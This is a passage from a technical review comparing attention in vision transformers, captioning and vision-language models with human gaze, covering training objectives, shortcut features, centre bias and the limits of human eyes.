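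Other work traces the effect of text in images to particular attention heads in CLIP. *Dyslexify* (2025) scores each head by how much of the summary token's attention to the image falls on patches with text. But attention weights don't always reveal these heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shows two heads whose attention maps didn't clearly pick out the text, although maps of each patch's contribution to the output did. Changing the attention weights in the heads that paper identified corrected CLIP's answer in both examples it examines, without any instruction to ignore the text.

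## What the training objective and the training data each contribute

CLIP's sensitivity to written words in images comes from its training, but the cause could be the objective of matching images with captions or the particular images and captions in the training data. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed, which few studies of attention do.

### Labels or self-supervision on the same photographs

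In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 vision transformers, with 4, 8 or 12 layers, on the 1,281,167 photographs of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Half of the models learned to predict each photograph's category. The other half learned through DINO, a self-supervised method, meaning it uses no labels.

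DINO trains two copies of a model, a student and a teacher. Both produce probabilities over 65,536 categories that have no meaning at the start, and training minimises

−Σ P_t log P_s

where P_t is the teacher's probability for a category and P_s the student's. The student receives small and large crops of a photograph, but the teacher receives only large ones. The student therefore has to produce from a detail what the teacher produces from most of the scene.

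Both methods used the same photographs and made 300 passes through them. The match isn't perfect, because the crops are part of DINO and each method kept its own default settings, so the experiment strictly compares two training recipes.

The researchers then showed the models, frame by frame, a 77-second video that 104 people had watched. They treated the brightest point of each attention head's map as that head's gaze position. They defined the distance between two viewers, human or model, as the median distance between their gaze positions over the whole video. They used these distances for each model's five best-matching heads to calculate how far the model was from the typical human viewer.

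The 12-layer DINO models were the only group that did not differ significantly from non-autistic adults (p = 0.10), though this does not show that the two were the same. At every depth, the models trained with labels were further from people than the DINO models were. A classic saliency program was the furthest.

Choosing the best heads inflates every model's results. It also favours deeper models, because a 12-layer model has 72 heads to choose from and a 4-layer model has only 24, so some of the improvement with depth may come from this selection. Selection can't explain the difference between models trained with DINO and those trained with labels, since models of the same depth had the same number of heads.

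In a second set of films, the result held only for those with human actors. DINO models matched human gaze less well on cartoons and worse still on nature films, where the saliency program came closer. Three models trained directly on human gaze stayed close to it on all three kinds of film. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) also uses human gaze to tune a vision transformer.

### Heads for faces, figures and backgrounds

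Yamamoto and colleagues also sorted the 144 heads in the DINO layers that matched people best, which were layers 7 and 8 of the 8-layer models and layers 9 and 10 of the 12-layer ones. The heads fell into three groups.

| Group | Heads | Where the attention falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | 24 | Faces, mainly that of the main character |
| G2 | 92 | Whole people or animals, with sharp outlines |
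| G3 | 28 | The background |

The G1 heads were the closest to human gaze, but their attention was on a face 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults' gaze. It was on the eyes about as often as adults' gaze was (42% and 43%) but on the mouth far more often (32% and 12%). In a scene of two boys talking, adults switched between the faces four times in six seconds, while the G1 heads' attention mostly stayed on one boy. The models processed each frame separately, so they had no information about who was moving or speaking.

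Why would a model trained without labels develop heads for faces? Yamamoto and colleagues point to the training data. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, 98 had a recognisable human face and 388 had an animal with a recognisable head. A feature that is present with probability p carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is highest, at 1 bit, when p is one half. A feature found in a tenth of the photographs carries only 0.47 bits. DINO rewards outputs that carry a lot of information about the photograph, so faces would be unusually useful to it.

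This is a guess, and the data can't be the whole explanation, because the models that used labels were trained on the same faces. Many other things must also appear in about half of the photographs. Training DINO on photographs without faces would show whether the G1 heads still develop.

The models received no instructions in this experiment, so a match with human gaze isn't evidence of goal-driven attention. Yamamoto and colleagues argue that a transformer still has a form of top-down attention because its summary token sends queries to the patches. But those queries depend only on the frame and on training, neither of which changes with the viewer's current goal.

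### Other comparisons of objective and data

In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's patch vectors show which parts of a picture belong to the same object. They put two dots on a photograph and trained a small network to tell from the vectors at the dots whether both were on the same object. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy for transformers of the same size.

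| Training | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| Filling in missing patches | 80.7% | not tested |
| DINO and its successor DINOv2 | 76.5% | 89.0% |

On the smaller dataset, replacing labels with either self-supervised method helped more than keeping labels and moving to the larger dataset. DINOv2 improved on DINO by much more, but it changed both the method and the data, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The benefit of more data also depended on the architecture. With labels, the larger dataset added 1.6 percentage points for the transformer and 7.4 for a convolutional network, an older design that combines information from neighbouring pixels. These results concern the information in patch vectors, which affects attention weights but doesn't determine them.

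*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) isolates the effect of the objective more cleanly. Its networks were all trained on ImageNet, some to predict the usual 1,000 categories and others to predict a much smaller set. Very coarse categories were enough to produce human-like representations.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) offers the best comparison of training data. It measures how far the features a model learns also appear in other models. Seven CLIP models with the same design and objective but different training datasets hardly differed on this measure. Extremely narrow data did lower the score. Among four other models that differed only in their training data, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored at least 0.102. Large collections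 of varied photographs may be similar enough that choosing one over another hardly affects this measure.

There is less evidence about the attention maps themselves. *FDSML* (2026) compares two formulations of pretraining and finds that one concentrates attention on the edges of objects, while the other also draws it to textured regions inside them. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) finds the same stray bright spots in the maps of models trained with labels, with captions and with DINOv2. Adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to DINOv2 removed the spots, so they are poor evidence about any particular objective.

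### Whether self-attention selects or only groups

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that these models do not have attention in the psychological sense. They interpret the score between two tokens, a product of a query and a key, as a measure of similarity. Each layer therefore pulls a token towards others like it, which groups similar patches. They also argue that a vision transformer processes an image in one forward pass, with no feedback, so goals cannot affect the processing.

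In experiments, the vision models' attention grouped shapes by features such as colour. When one item differed from all the rest, the models generally gave more weight to the other items or to the background, whereas people and saliency programs give more weight to the item that differs.

Grouping would explain this failure. Suppose a display has 19 red items and one green one, and every token gives a score of 1 to items of its own colour and 0 to the others. After softmax, the green item receives a total weight of 0.49 from the 20 items, while each red item receives 1.03. The green item gets about half as much attention as each red one because no other item shares its colour.

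A query and a key come from different matrices, so two tokens can have a high attention score without being similar. Suppose a red token is (1, 0) and a blue one is (0, 1). If both matrices leave the tokens unchanged, red scores 1 with red and 0 with blue. If the key matrix instead swaps the two entries, those scores reverse. Training determines which pattern the model learns. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that in many models the early layers attend more to similar tokens and the late layers more to dissimilar ones, especially when the training objective was classification. The account of attention as grouping similar tokens therefore fits early layers best.

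Results from Yamamoto and colleagues' DINO models also contradict the claim about odd items. The models' G1 heads picked out an item with a unique colour, size, shape or orientation as well as the saliency program did. They also found a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching, which the program missed. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training, because they take the earlier result to come from models trained with labels. That is plausible, but they report results on these displays only for DINO and saliency models. Running their own label-trained transformers on the same displays would settle whether training explains the disagreement.

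Mehrani and Tsotsos are right that attention in an ordinary encoder isn't guided by goals, since the encoder never receives an instruction. But attention can follow an instruction without feedback. SteerViT's attention shifted with the prompt in a single forward pass because the prompt was one of its inputs.

### Learning to use a question

Giving a model the question as input may not be enough to make its attention follow the question, and the clearest evidence for this comes from text. In *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded how long people spent on each word of a passage after reading a question about it. They tried to predict those times from the attention weights of three language models, each with 144 heads. The models received the passage, the question and a possible answer as input.

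The researchers compared models at three stages of training. Models with random weights had learned nothing, pretrained models had learned to predict words from their context, and tuned models had also learned to answer questions about a passage. Predicted and actual reading times correlated at about 0.3 for the random models and about 0.5 for the pretrained ones. Tuning raised the correlation further for questions about a detail of the passage, but not for questions about its general meaning.

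Untrained models score 0.3, which is a reason for caution when comparing attention with gaze. Part of that score probably comes from how the models split text into tokens. Long words become several tokens, so they receive more total attention even if attention is spread evenly, and people also take longer to read long words.

In all three kinds of model, attention in the early layers depended on basic properties of the words. Only the tuned models had deep layers that favoured the words relevant to the question, although the pretrained models received the same question. An instruction in the input can therefore fail to direct attention if nothing in training required the model to use it.

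People showed a similar division between their first look at a word and later ones. A word's relevance to the question had little effect on how long they first looked at it, but it made them return to the word more often. When other people read the passages without knowing the question, relevance did not predict their reading times, and tuning gave the models no advantage.

Zou and colleagues conclude that optimising for a task shapes attention. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because tuning also exposed the models to new exam-style passages and questions. A stricter control would tune a model on the same passages and questions with the old objective of predicting words.

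### A cue that predicts where to look

*A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (Morgan, Albanna and Herman, 2025) keeps the task the same and changes how the model learns it. The small model receives seven images in a row. One of the first is a cue at the top left or bottom right. Four striped patches then appear, and on half of the trials one of them rotates. The model has to report any change. The cue's design indicates its validity, which is the probability (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) that a change, if there is one, will occur at the cued place.

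The model's memory feeds back into attention. The model multiplies the query from the current image by a query from memory, entry by entry, and does the same with the keys. A memory entry near zero removes the corresponding feature from the attention score, and a large one amplifies it. The cue can therefore keep influencing attention after it disappears.

When the cue was always valid, the model detected about 50% of 10-degree rotations at the cued place but only about 15% at the opposite one, and it was somewhat faster at the cued place. The difference mostly vanished when the cue was valid only 25% of the time. Such a cue carries no information, because each of the four patches is equally likely to change.

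Attention inside the model followed a similar course. When the cue appeared, almost all attention went to it and stayed there while the screen was blank. Attention spread out when the patches appeared, then returned to the cued location just before a change was due, more strongly for more valid cues. A large rotation elsewhere still drew attention away, leaving almost none on the cued location when the cue was 25% valid, but some when it was highly valid. Altering the attention weights at the moment of the change also changed the model's detection rate, so the weights affected its behaviour.

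These results came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is a reward for a correct response. Morgan and colleagues trained two other versions on the same task by giving them the right answers, either whether a change had occurred or which action to take at each step. Both performed reasonably well, but the cue had no effect on either. Changing only the learning signal can therefore determine whether attention is goal-driven. Rewarded models that combined memory and images in other ways had weaker cueing effects, so reward wasn't sufficient on its own. These findings come from one simple task and don't establish that models trained on labelled photographs generally ignore cues.

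The training data also mattered. The cue is given at the time of viewing, like an instruction, but its effect depends on how often it was right during training. A cue that is right 100% of the time and one that is right 25% of the time both mark a place, and the model can learn to rely on one more than the other only through training.

### When task-specific attention helps

Two ablation studies compare a model with and without goal-driven attention to test when it improves accuracy. Both use VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The attention component is a set of numbers that multiply the network's features, strengthening some and weakening others. The researchers train these numbers for each task and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The numbers don't depend on the current image.

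*The perceptual boost of visual attention is task-dependent in naturalistic settings* (Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues, 2020) defined a task as a subset of the ImageNet categories. Task-specific attention always raised accuracy on categories in the subset and lowered it on the others. The gain shrank by about four percentage points each time the number of categories in the subset doubled. A feature that helps with some categories may hurt with others, so a broader task forces more compromises.

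*Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues, 2021) used 2,000 tasks of two categories each. The best predictor of how much attention helped was difficulty, defined as the original network's error rate. An increase of one standard deviation in difficulty raised the gain from attention by 12 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for clutter. Object size made no significant difference. Many accounts of human attention, by contrast, link its benefit to both clutter and object size.

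Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute this to the training distribution. To do well on all 1,000 categories, the network has to give less weight to features that would distinguish a few of them, and task-specific attention restores those features. The numbers moved further from their original values for harder tasks, which supports this explanation.

Some of the link between gain and difficulty is automatic. A network that is wrong on 10% of images can gain at most 10 points, while one that is wrong on 60% can gain up to 60. If attention removed two thirds of the errors on every task, the gain would rise by 0.67 points for each point of difficulty, close to the reported slope of 0.675. The gains may also reflect a preference for certain answers. Half of the images used to train the attention came from two categories, so the network could learn to name those two more readily. Testing it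 only on images from those categories would not show how often it mislabels other images as one of the two.

Both studies also use "task" to mean something closer to a training objective than an instruction, since each new task requires more training.

### Shortcut features

A model can also learn to rely on a feature that often appears with an object but isn't part of it. If most clocks in the training photographs hang in kitchens, a model can score well by recognising kitchens. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, because it works on the training data but fails when a clock hangs in a garage. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) gives an example of ordinary vision transformers correctly classifying a photograph of a cat without attending to the cat.

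A model may use a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the image. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability. They varied the two separately in artificial data with two classes and two features, a core feature and a potential shortcut. The sign of the core feature gave the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut was right no more often than that.

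Hermann and colleagues made the shortcut more available by multiplying its values before mixing it and the core feature into the input. Multiplying by 64, for example, adds no information, so an ideal classifier would ignore the change. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. They measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier would.

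When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When that feature was available enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the available feature. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, had little bias, and a mathematical analysis of simple two-layer networks showed the same contrast.

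The effect also appeared in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even if the square's colour predicted the class better. This may be why models often use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

A feature's availability, meaning how easy it is to extract, is hard to judge from a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose as the shortcut became more closely correlated with the right label. A feature can therefore seem easy to extract partly because it was useful for predicting the label. Hermann and colleagues avoided this problem by setting both the feature's availability and its correlation with the label in the data.

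Their experiments measured which features decided the answer and did not map attention. Still, they suggest that object size can affect a model during training. If large objects were easier to learn from, the trained matrices may direct more attention to the kinds of object that were usually large, even in a photograph where one of them is small and inconspicuous. Neither a saliency map of that photograph nor the question put to the model would then predict the attention.

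## Where model attention differs from human gaze

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that the captioning models whose attention best matched people's gaze changed their attention least between tasks. They trained four small models on the same data. Each model paired an encoder, either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT), with a decoder, the part that writes the caption. The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, which carries forward a running summary of the text so far.

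The comparison used 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. An eye tracker recorded 22 people as they described every photograph in general terms, and another 27 as they picked one person in each photograph and said what that person was paying attention to (the social task). The models wrote captions for both tasks, and the researchers averaged each model's attention over the words of its caption to get an attention map. They calculated the rank correlation between this map and each viewer's fixation map. The fixation maps of two viewers doing the same task had an average correlation of 0.248 for describing and 0.272 for the social task, which the researchers treat as the human ceiling.

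| Encoder and decoder | Share of ceiling, describing | Share of ceiling, social | Similarity between tasks | Patches attended (of 196) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN, LSTM | 89% | 89% | 0.745 | about 195 |
| ViT, LSTM | 83% | 81% | 0.767 | about 195 |
| CNN, transformer | 60% | 74% | 0.344 | 91–118 |
| ViT, transformer | 47% | 57% | 0.349 | 121–148 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0.658 | 18–26 |

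Similarity between tasks is the rank correlation between the two maps of the same photograph, so a lower number means attention changed more. The last column expresses each map's entropy as the number of patches that would give the same entropy if they shared attention equally.

The transformer models' attention maps changed much more between tasks than people's gaze maps did, while the LSTM models' maps changed less. A good match with gaze is therefore poor evidence that a model's attention is goal-driven.

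The models learned the second task, the social one, through extra training rather than from an instruction. All four first learned to describe photographs from about 414,000 captions. Christian and colleagues then trained them further on 3,299 captions that 17 other people had produced for the social task. The describing maps come from the models before this extra training and the social maps from the models after it, so the change between them is an effect of training. Some of that change may have nothing to do with the task, since further training on any captions would alter the maps a little. Giving the models the same amount of extra training on general captions would show how much of the change is unrelated to the task.

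### What a score near the ceiling means

A perfect model could exceed this ceiling, which is the correlation between two viewers' maps. Suppose each viewer's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and two viewers' maps correlate at ρ. A perfect map of the shared pattern would then correlate with each viewer's map at √ρ, because only one of the two maps would be noisy. For describing, ρ is 0.248, so a perfect model would reach about 0.50, twice the ceiling. The best model's correlation of 0.222 is 89% of the ceiling, so it predicts a viewer's map almost as well as another viewer's map does, but it is less than half of what a perfect model could achieve.

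Noise also makes people seem to change more between tasks than they do. The human figure of 0.658 compares the average map of one group with the average map of the other. Under the same assumption, the reliability of an average over n viewers is

nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives 0.88 for the 22 people who described the photographs and 0.91 for the 27 who did the social task. Dividing 0.658 by √(0.88 × 0.91) gives about 0.74, almost the same as the value for the LSTM models. So the LSTM models may have changed about as much as people did, while the transformer models changed even more relative to people than the table suggests.

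The LSTM models' attention could match human gaze well despite being almost perfectly even, because rank correlation uses only the order of the patches. A map whose weights range from 0.0049 to 0.0053 can score as well as a sharply peaked map that puts the patches in the same order. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may also do well because they cover the places people look at while exploring a new picture.

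To test the effect of smoothness, they blurred each model's map by the amount that suited it best. This raised all the scores, and the LSTM models still scored highest. On the social task, however, the gap between the two models with convolutional encoders fell from 15 percentage points to 7.

The way the researchers chose attention heads can't explain the LSTM models' lead, because it could only have helped the transformer models. An LSTM model produces one map for each word, while each transformer decoder has 32 heads. For each task, the researchers chose the head that best matched gaze on four fifths of the photographs and tested it on the rest, and they got the same head every time. The results therefore describe only one or two heads in each transformer model, and the other heads may change more or less between tasks.

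Centre bias explains more. A map of where people looked, on average, in the other 199 photographs reached 94% of the ceiling for describing, more than any of the four models did. The table shows how some of the scores changed when the researchers removed this shared bias with a partial correlation and recalculated the ceiling the same way.

| Predictor | Describing, before and after | Social, before and after |
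| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN with LSTM | 89%, 54% | 89%, 68% |
| ViT with LSTM | 83%, 63% | 81%, 66% |
| Spectral residual (a saliency program) | 77%, 72% | 68%, 60% |
| Outlines of all the people | 80%, 72% | 98%, 92% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94%, 89% | 86%, 78% |

After the correction, the LSTM's advantage over the transformer shrank, and in the description task it was no longer statistically significant with a convolutional encoder. In that task, a saliency program that uses no information about objects or captions did better than all four trained models. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers blurred its maps by the amount that worked best but left the models' maps unchanged.

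Molmo, a much larger vision-language model, did best, and it also uses a transformer decoder, so the weak scores of the small transformer models are not typical of all transformer decoders. The researchers note that their two decoders differed in size and depth, which may explain some of the difference between them.

### Attention maps and the brain

Christian and colleagues also used the models' attention maps to predict brain activity. They used existing brain scans of eight people viewing about 1,000 photographs, and fitted a regression that predicted the response at each point of the visual cortex from the 196 values in a model's attention map. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which helps to control where people attend, but found the worst there. Predictions were better in early visual areas and in areas that respond to objects and people.

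One likely reason is that the people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph and judged whether they had seen it before, which didn't require them to pick out what a person writing a caption would. An attention map also shows where things are in a picture, so it can predict visual responses even if it has little in common with the brain's attention. Edge strength in each patch predicted responses in early visual areas better than the trained models did, but it did worse in later areas.

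The decoder had mattered most for gaze, but only the encoder consistently affected predictions of brain activity, and the convolutional network did better. Among the models with that encoder, the one with the transformer decoder predicted brain activity better than the one with the LSTM, although the LSTM model had matched gaze better. The model whose attention best matches human gaze may therefore not be the one that best predicts brain activity.

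### Small objects, living things and the centre

An overall score gives little information about what people and models prefer. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) measures three specific preferences in a vision transformer that classifies photographs, before and after tuning its attention on human data. The data came from people who moved a cursor over a blurred picture to the places they wanted to see, a common substitute for eye tracking. Knights retrained only the matrices that compute attention, about a third of the model. The training penalised both differences between the model's attention rollout and the human map and changes in the model's summary of the image.

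A control model received the same training, but with the human maps shuffled so that each photograph was paired with another photograph's map. Each of the first two rows in the table shows the difference between two average attention densities (attention per unit of area). "Living things" means people and animals.

| Measure | People | Original model | Shuffled control | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
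| Small objects minus large objects | +0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | +0.009 |
| Living things minus other objects | +0.077 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.029 |
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

The original model slightly favoured large objects, while people favoured small ones. Tuning reversed the model's preference and closed about two fifths of the gap with people. It closed only about a seventh of the gap for living things and a tenth for entropy. The shuffled control, which was tuned on maps from other photographs, moved a quarter to a half as far in the same direction. Such maps can teach a model little except general biases, such as favouring the centre, so some of the tuned model's improvement probably comes from those biases too.

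The human maps contain the preference for small objects, so a model that copies the maps more closely will pick it up. The reversed size preference therefore doesn't support Knights's claim of a deeper change than copying where people look. The tuning didn't reduce the model's accuracy at classifying photographs. The same approach failed with a convolutional network, where the correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. But Knights had to use a different kind of attention map for that network and retrained a different part of it, so the architecture may not be the cause.

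Models trained on human gaze can also learn people's general viewing habits better than how people look at a particular picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) tested four deep networks trained on recordings of human attention and two classical programs that compute salience from the image alone. For 83 news photographs, the study used a regression to estimate how strongly each map followed four properties of a location, including closeness to the centre and local contrast. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a one-standard-deviation rise in the property raises the map's value by half a standard deviation.

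For the deep networks, the coefficients were 0.43 to 0.55 for the centre and 0.08 to 0.12 for contrast. The classical programs showed the opposite pattern, with 0.06 to 0.10 for the centre and 0.39 to 0.54 for contrast. The results for 250 laboratory photographs were similar. A gaze-trained network's success at predicting gaze doesn't mean that contrast draws people's eyes, even though researchers often call both kinds of model "bottom-up".

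Sirotkina then compared the maps with the gaze of 2,993 American adults, recorded by webcam as they viewed the news photographs at home. A map with only a blob in the middle had an AUC of 0.715, higher than any of the six models. The deep networks scored 0.681 to 0.692 and the classical programs 0.549 to 0.563. When the comparison points came from gaze on other photographs, the blob's score fell to 0.502 and the deep networks scored 0.534 to 0.543. A map made from other people's gaze on the same photograph scored only 0.547.

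Webcam recordings have a typical error of 3.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 in the laboratory, and this error hides much of what a model could predict. All four deep networks beat the blob on the laboratory photographs. But the blob kept its lead among the tenth of webcam viewers with the most precise recordings, so measurement error doesn't seem to fully explain that lead.

### A decade of comparisons

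Centre bias also complicated one of the first large comparisons of human and model attention. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts needed to answer the question. Maps of the regions that different people sharpened had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other. The best question-answering model's attention correlated with these maps at only 0.26, while a saliency model that never received the question reached 0.50.

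The order reversed when Das and colleagues dropped every human map that correlated positively with a central blob. The question-answering model then scored 0.11 and the saliency model −0.06. But this correction is too strong, because it keeps only cases where the relevant parts were away from the centre, and a model with a centre bias is bound to do badly on those. The average correlation with the blob was 0.88 for the saliency model's maps and 0.46 for the human maps. Using these averages to calculate a partial correlation that controls for the blob gives the saliency model about 0.22, so its maps did contain some information about where people needed to look. The comparison can't settle which model was better, but both matched people much less closely than people matched each other.

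The attention of captioning models also differed from human gaze. He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019), in *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, recorded five people's gaze while they described 1,000 photographs aloud. A saliency model predicted that gaze better than the attention of an LSTM captioning model did, with an NSS of 1.62 compared with 1.13. The saliency model had learned from people's gaze during free viewing, which may explain its advantage. In Christian and colleagues' later study, a similar captioning model did at least as well as three saliency programs, but those programs had not learned from gaze.

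He and colleagues also checked whether the captioning model wrote better captions for photographs on which its attention was more like people's. Caption quality was almost unrelated to this similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.01 for where the model attended and −0.05 for the order in which it attended.

Among models that classify photographs, the most accurate ones match human judgments of which parts of a picture matter less closely than some less accurate ones do. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps from an online game in which people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object. They used gradients to measure which pixels affected each network's decision. DenseNet121 matched the human maps best, reaching 38% of the agreement between people.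 Among more accurate networks, the match declined as accuracy rose. The most accurate network, which was right 85.8% of the time, reached only 22%, the same as one that was right 63% of the time. The average of all the human maps, which was brightest at the centre, matched individual human maps better than half of the networks did.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same decline in a larger set of several hundred networks, about 30% of which were as accurate as people. Networks became more like people as their accuracy rose to a certain level, then less like them as it rose further. The newer networks often relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks. Linsley and Serre also worked on the 2022 study, and both studies used data from the same game, so this is not an independent confirmation.

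The measurement method could also explain some of the decline. Gradients with respect to pixels can be noisy, and they might be noisier in more accurate networks even if those networks use the same parts of the picture. But Linsley and colleagues report a similar turning point in an analysis without gradients, which used the networks' internal features to predict neural activity in monkeys' visual cortex. The predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. It is unlikely that noisy gradients caused one decline and something unrelated caused the other.

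Accuracy doesn't have to come at the cost of a human-like strategy. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to recognise objects while also reducing

Σ ‖m_i − h_i‖²

where m_i is the network's importance map at blur level i and h_i is the human map at the same level. They rescaled both maps first and set values below the average to 0, so the networks had to match only the parts that mattered most. The resulting networks were more accurate than the ordinary versions and also closer to people. Linsley and colleagues report that this training improved predictions of the monkeys' neurons as well, although it had used only human maps. Changing the objective can also bring attention closer to gaze without any human maps, as Yamamoto and colleagues found with self-supervised training.

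More recent work finds a similar tension in models that view a picture through a series of small glimpses. In *EVA*, Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) trained such models to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They scored how well the sequence of glimpses matched people's gaze, after subtracting the score for always looking at the centre. A model with a strong image-processing network was right 70.0% of the time but scored −0.023 for gaze. Another model replaced that network with two mechanisms. One made the next glimpse more variable when the model was uncertain, and the other limited how much each glimpse changed the model's running summary. This raised the gaze score to 0.057 but lowered accuracy to 62.4%. A model with all three components did best on both measures, with 79.8% accuracy and a gaze score of 0.064.

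These models are all classifiers that receive no instruction, so the decline may not extend to vision-language models. Molmo, a large vision-language model, matched gaze better than any of the four small captioning models once centre bias was removed, but Qwen3.5 9B, which is also large, did worse than most of them.

### Differences that come from having eyes

Human gaze and model attention would still differ in some ways if a person and a model had the same priorities. People see sharply only where they are looking, so a few fixations cover only a small part of a picture, and human fixation maps are concentrated. A vision transformer doesn't have to concentrate its attention this way. The gap between 18 patches and 195 therefore doesn't show that people are more selective about what matters.

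The preference for small objects may have a similar cause. People can often recognise a large object from the corner of the eye, but may have to look straight at a small one. The way Knights measured the preference adds to the effect, because a blurred fixation covers all of a small object but only part of a large one. One fixation on each therefore gives the small object the higher density, so people could appear to favour small objects even if both mattered equally to them.

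Order and timing exist only for a viewer that looks at one place after another. Zhang's models named points in an order that matched people's search poorly, but the models didn't have to move between those points. A static map also can't represent how long people look. In Sirotkina's analysis of 12,056 museum visitors, those aged 75 and over made 17% fewer fixations than those aged 19 to 34 and held each one 23% longer. A saliency map is the same for both groups, although the older visitors would see less of the picture in the same time.

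Murlidaran and colleagues tested how much the eye's limits affect where people look by giving their artificial viewer similar limits. They adjusted the blur away from its fixations until the model, when it followed people's recorded fixations, described scenes as accurately as those people did. They then retrained it with much weaker or much stronger blur. Both versions matched human fixations less well, mainly because they looked at text and objects less often. The goal of understanding the scene stayed the same, so where people look depends on what their eyes can resolve as well as on what matters to them.

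Limited vision can also produce behavior that researchers had to build into the classic saliency programs, such as moving on from a place already selected. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eye-like sampling to classify pictures or to label every part of them. The model learned where to look from the task alone, and its fixation patterns differed across tasks and datasets. It also learned to avoid places it had just viewed, which a model that takes in the whole picture at once does not need to do.

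The opposite approach is to give people a task that avoids the limits of their eyes. In the game Fel and colleagues used, people could inspect the picture before marking what mattered with a mouse, so the need to look at one place at a time can't easily explain why accurate networks rely on different features. In Sirotkina's museum data, people's priorities also differed by age. Children aged 3 to 6 spent 6.4% of their viewing time on text, compared with 21.6% for young adults. Most children that age can't read yet, so they get little from text. The gaze-trained networks gave text 13.6% of their map, which matches neither group.

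Human viewers also seem to give people higher priority than Murlidaran and colleagues' model does. With blur that matched human vision, the model looked at people more than at anything else in the scene, but still less often than the human viewers did. Visual limits can't easily explain this gap, because the model's were roughly the same as the viewers'. The model's only task was to describe the scene, and people may look at one another for other reasons.
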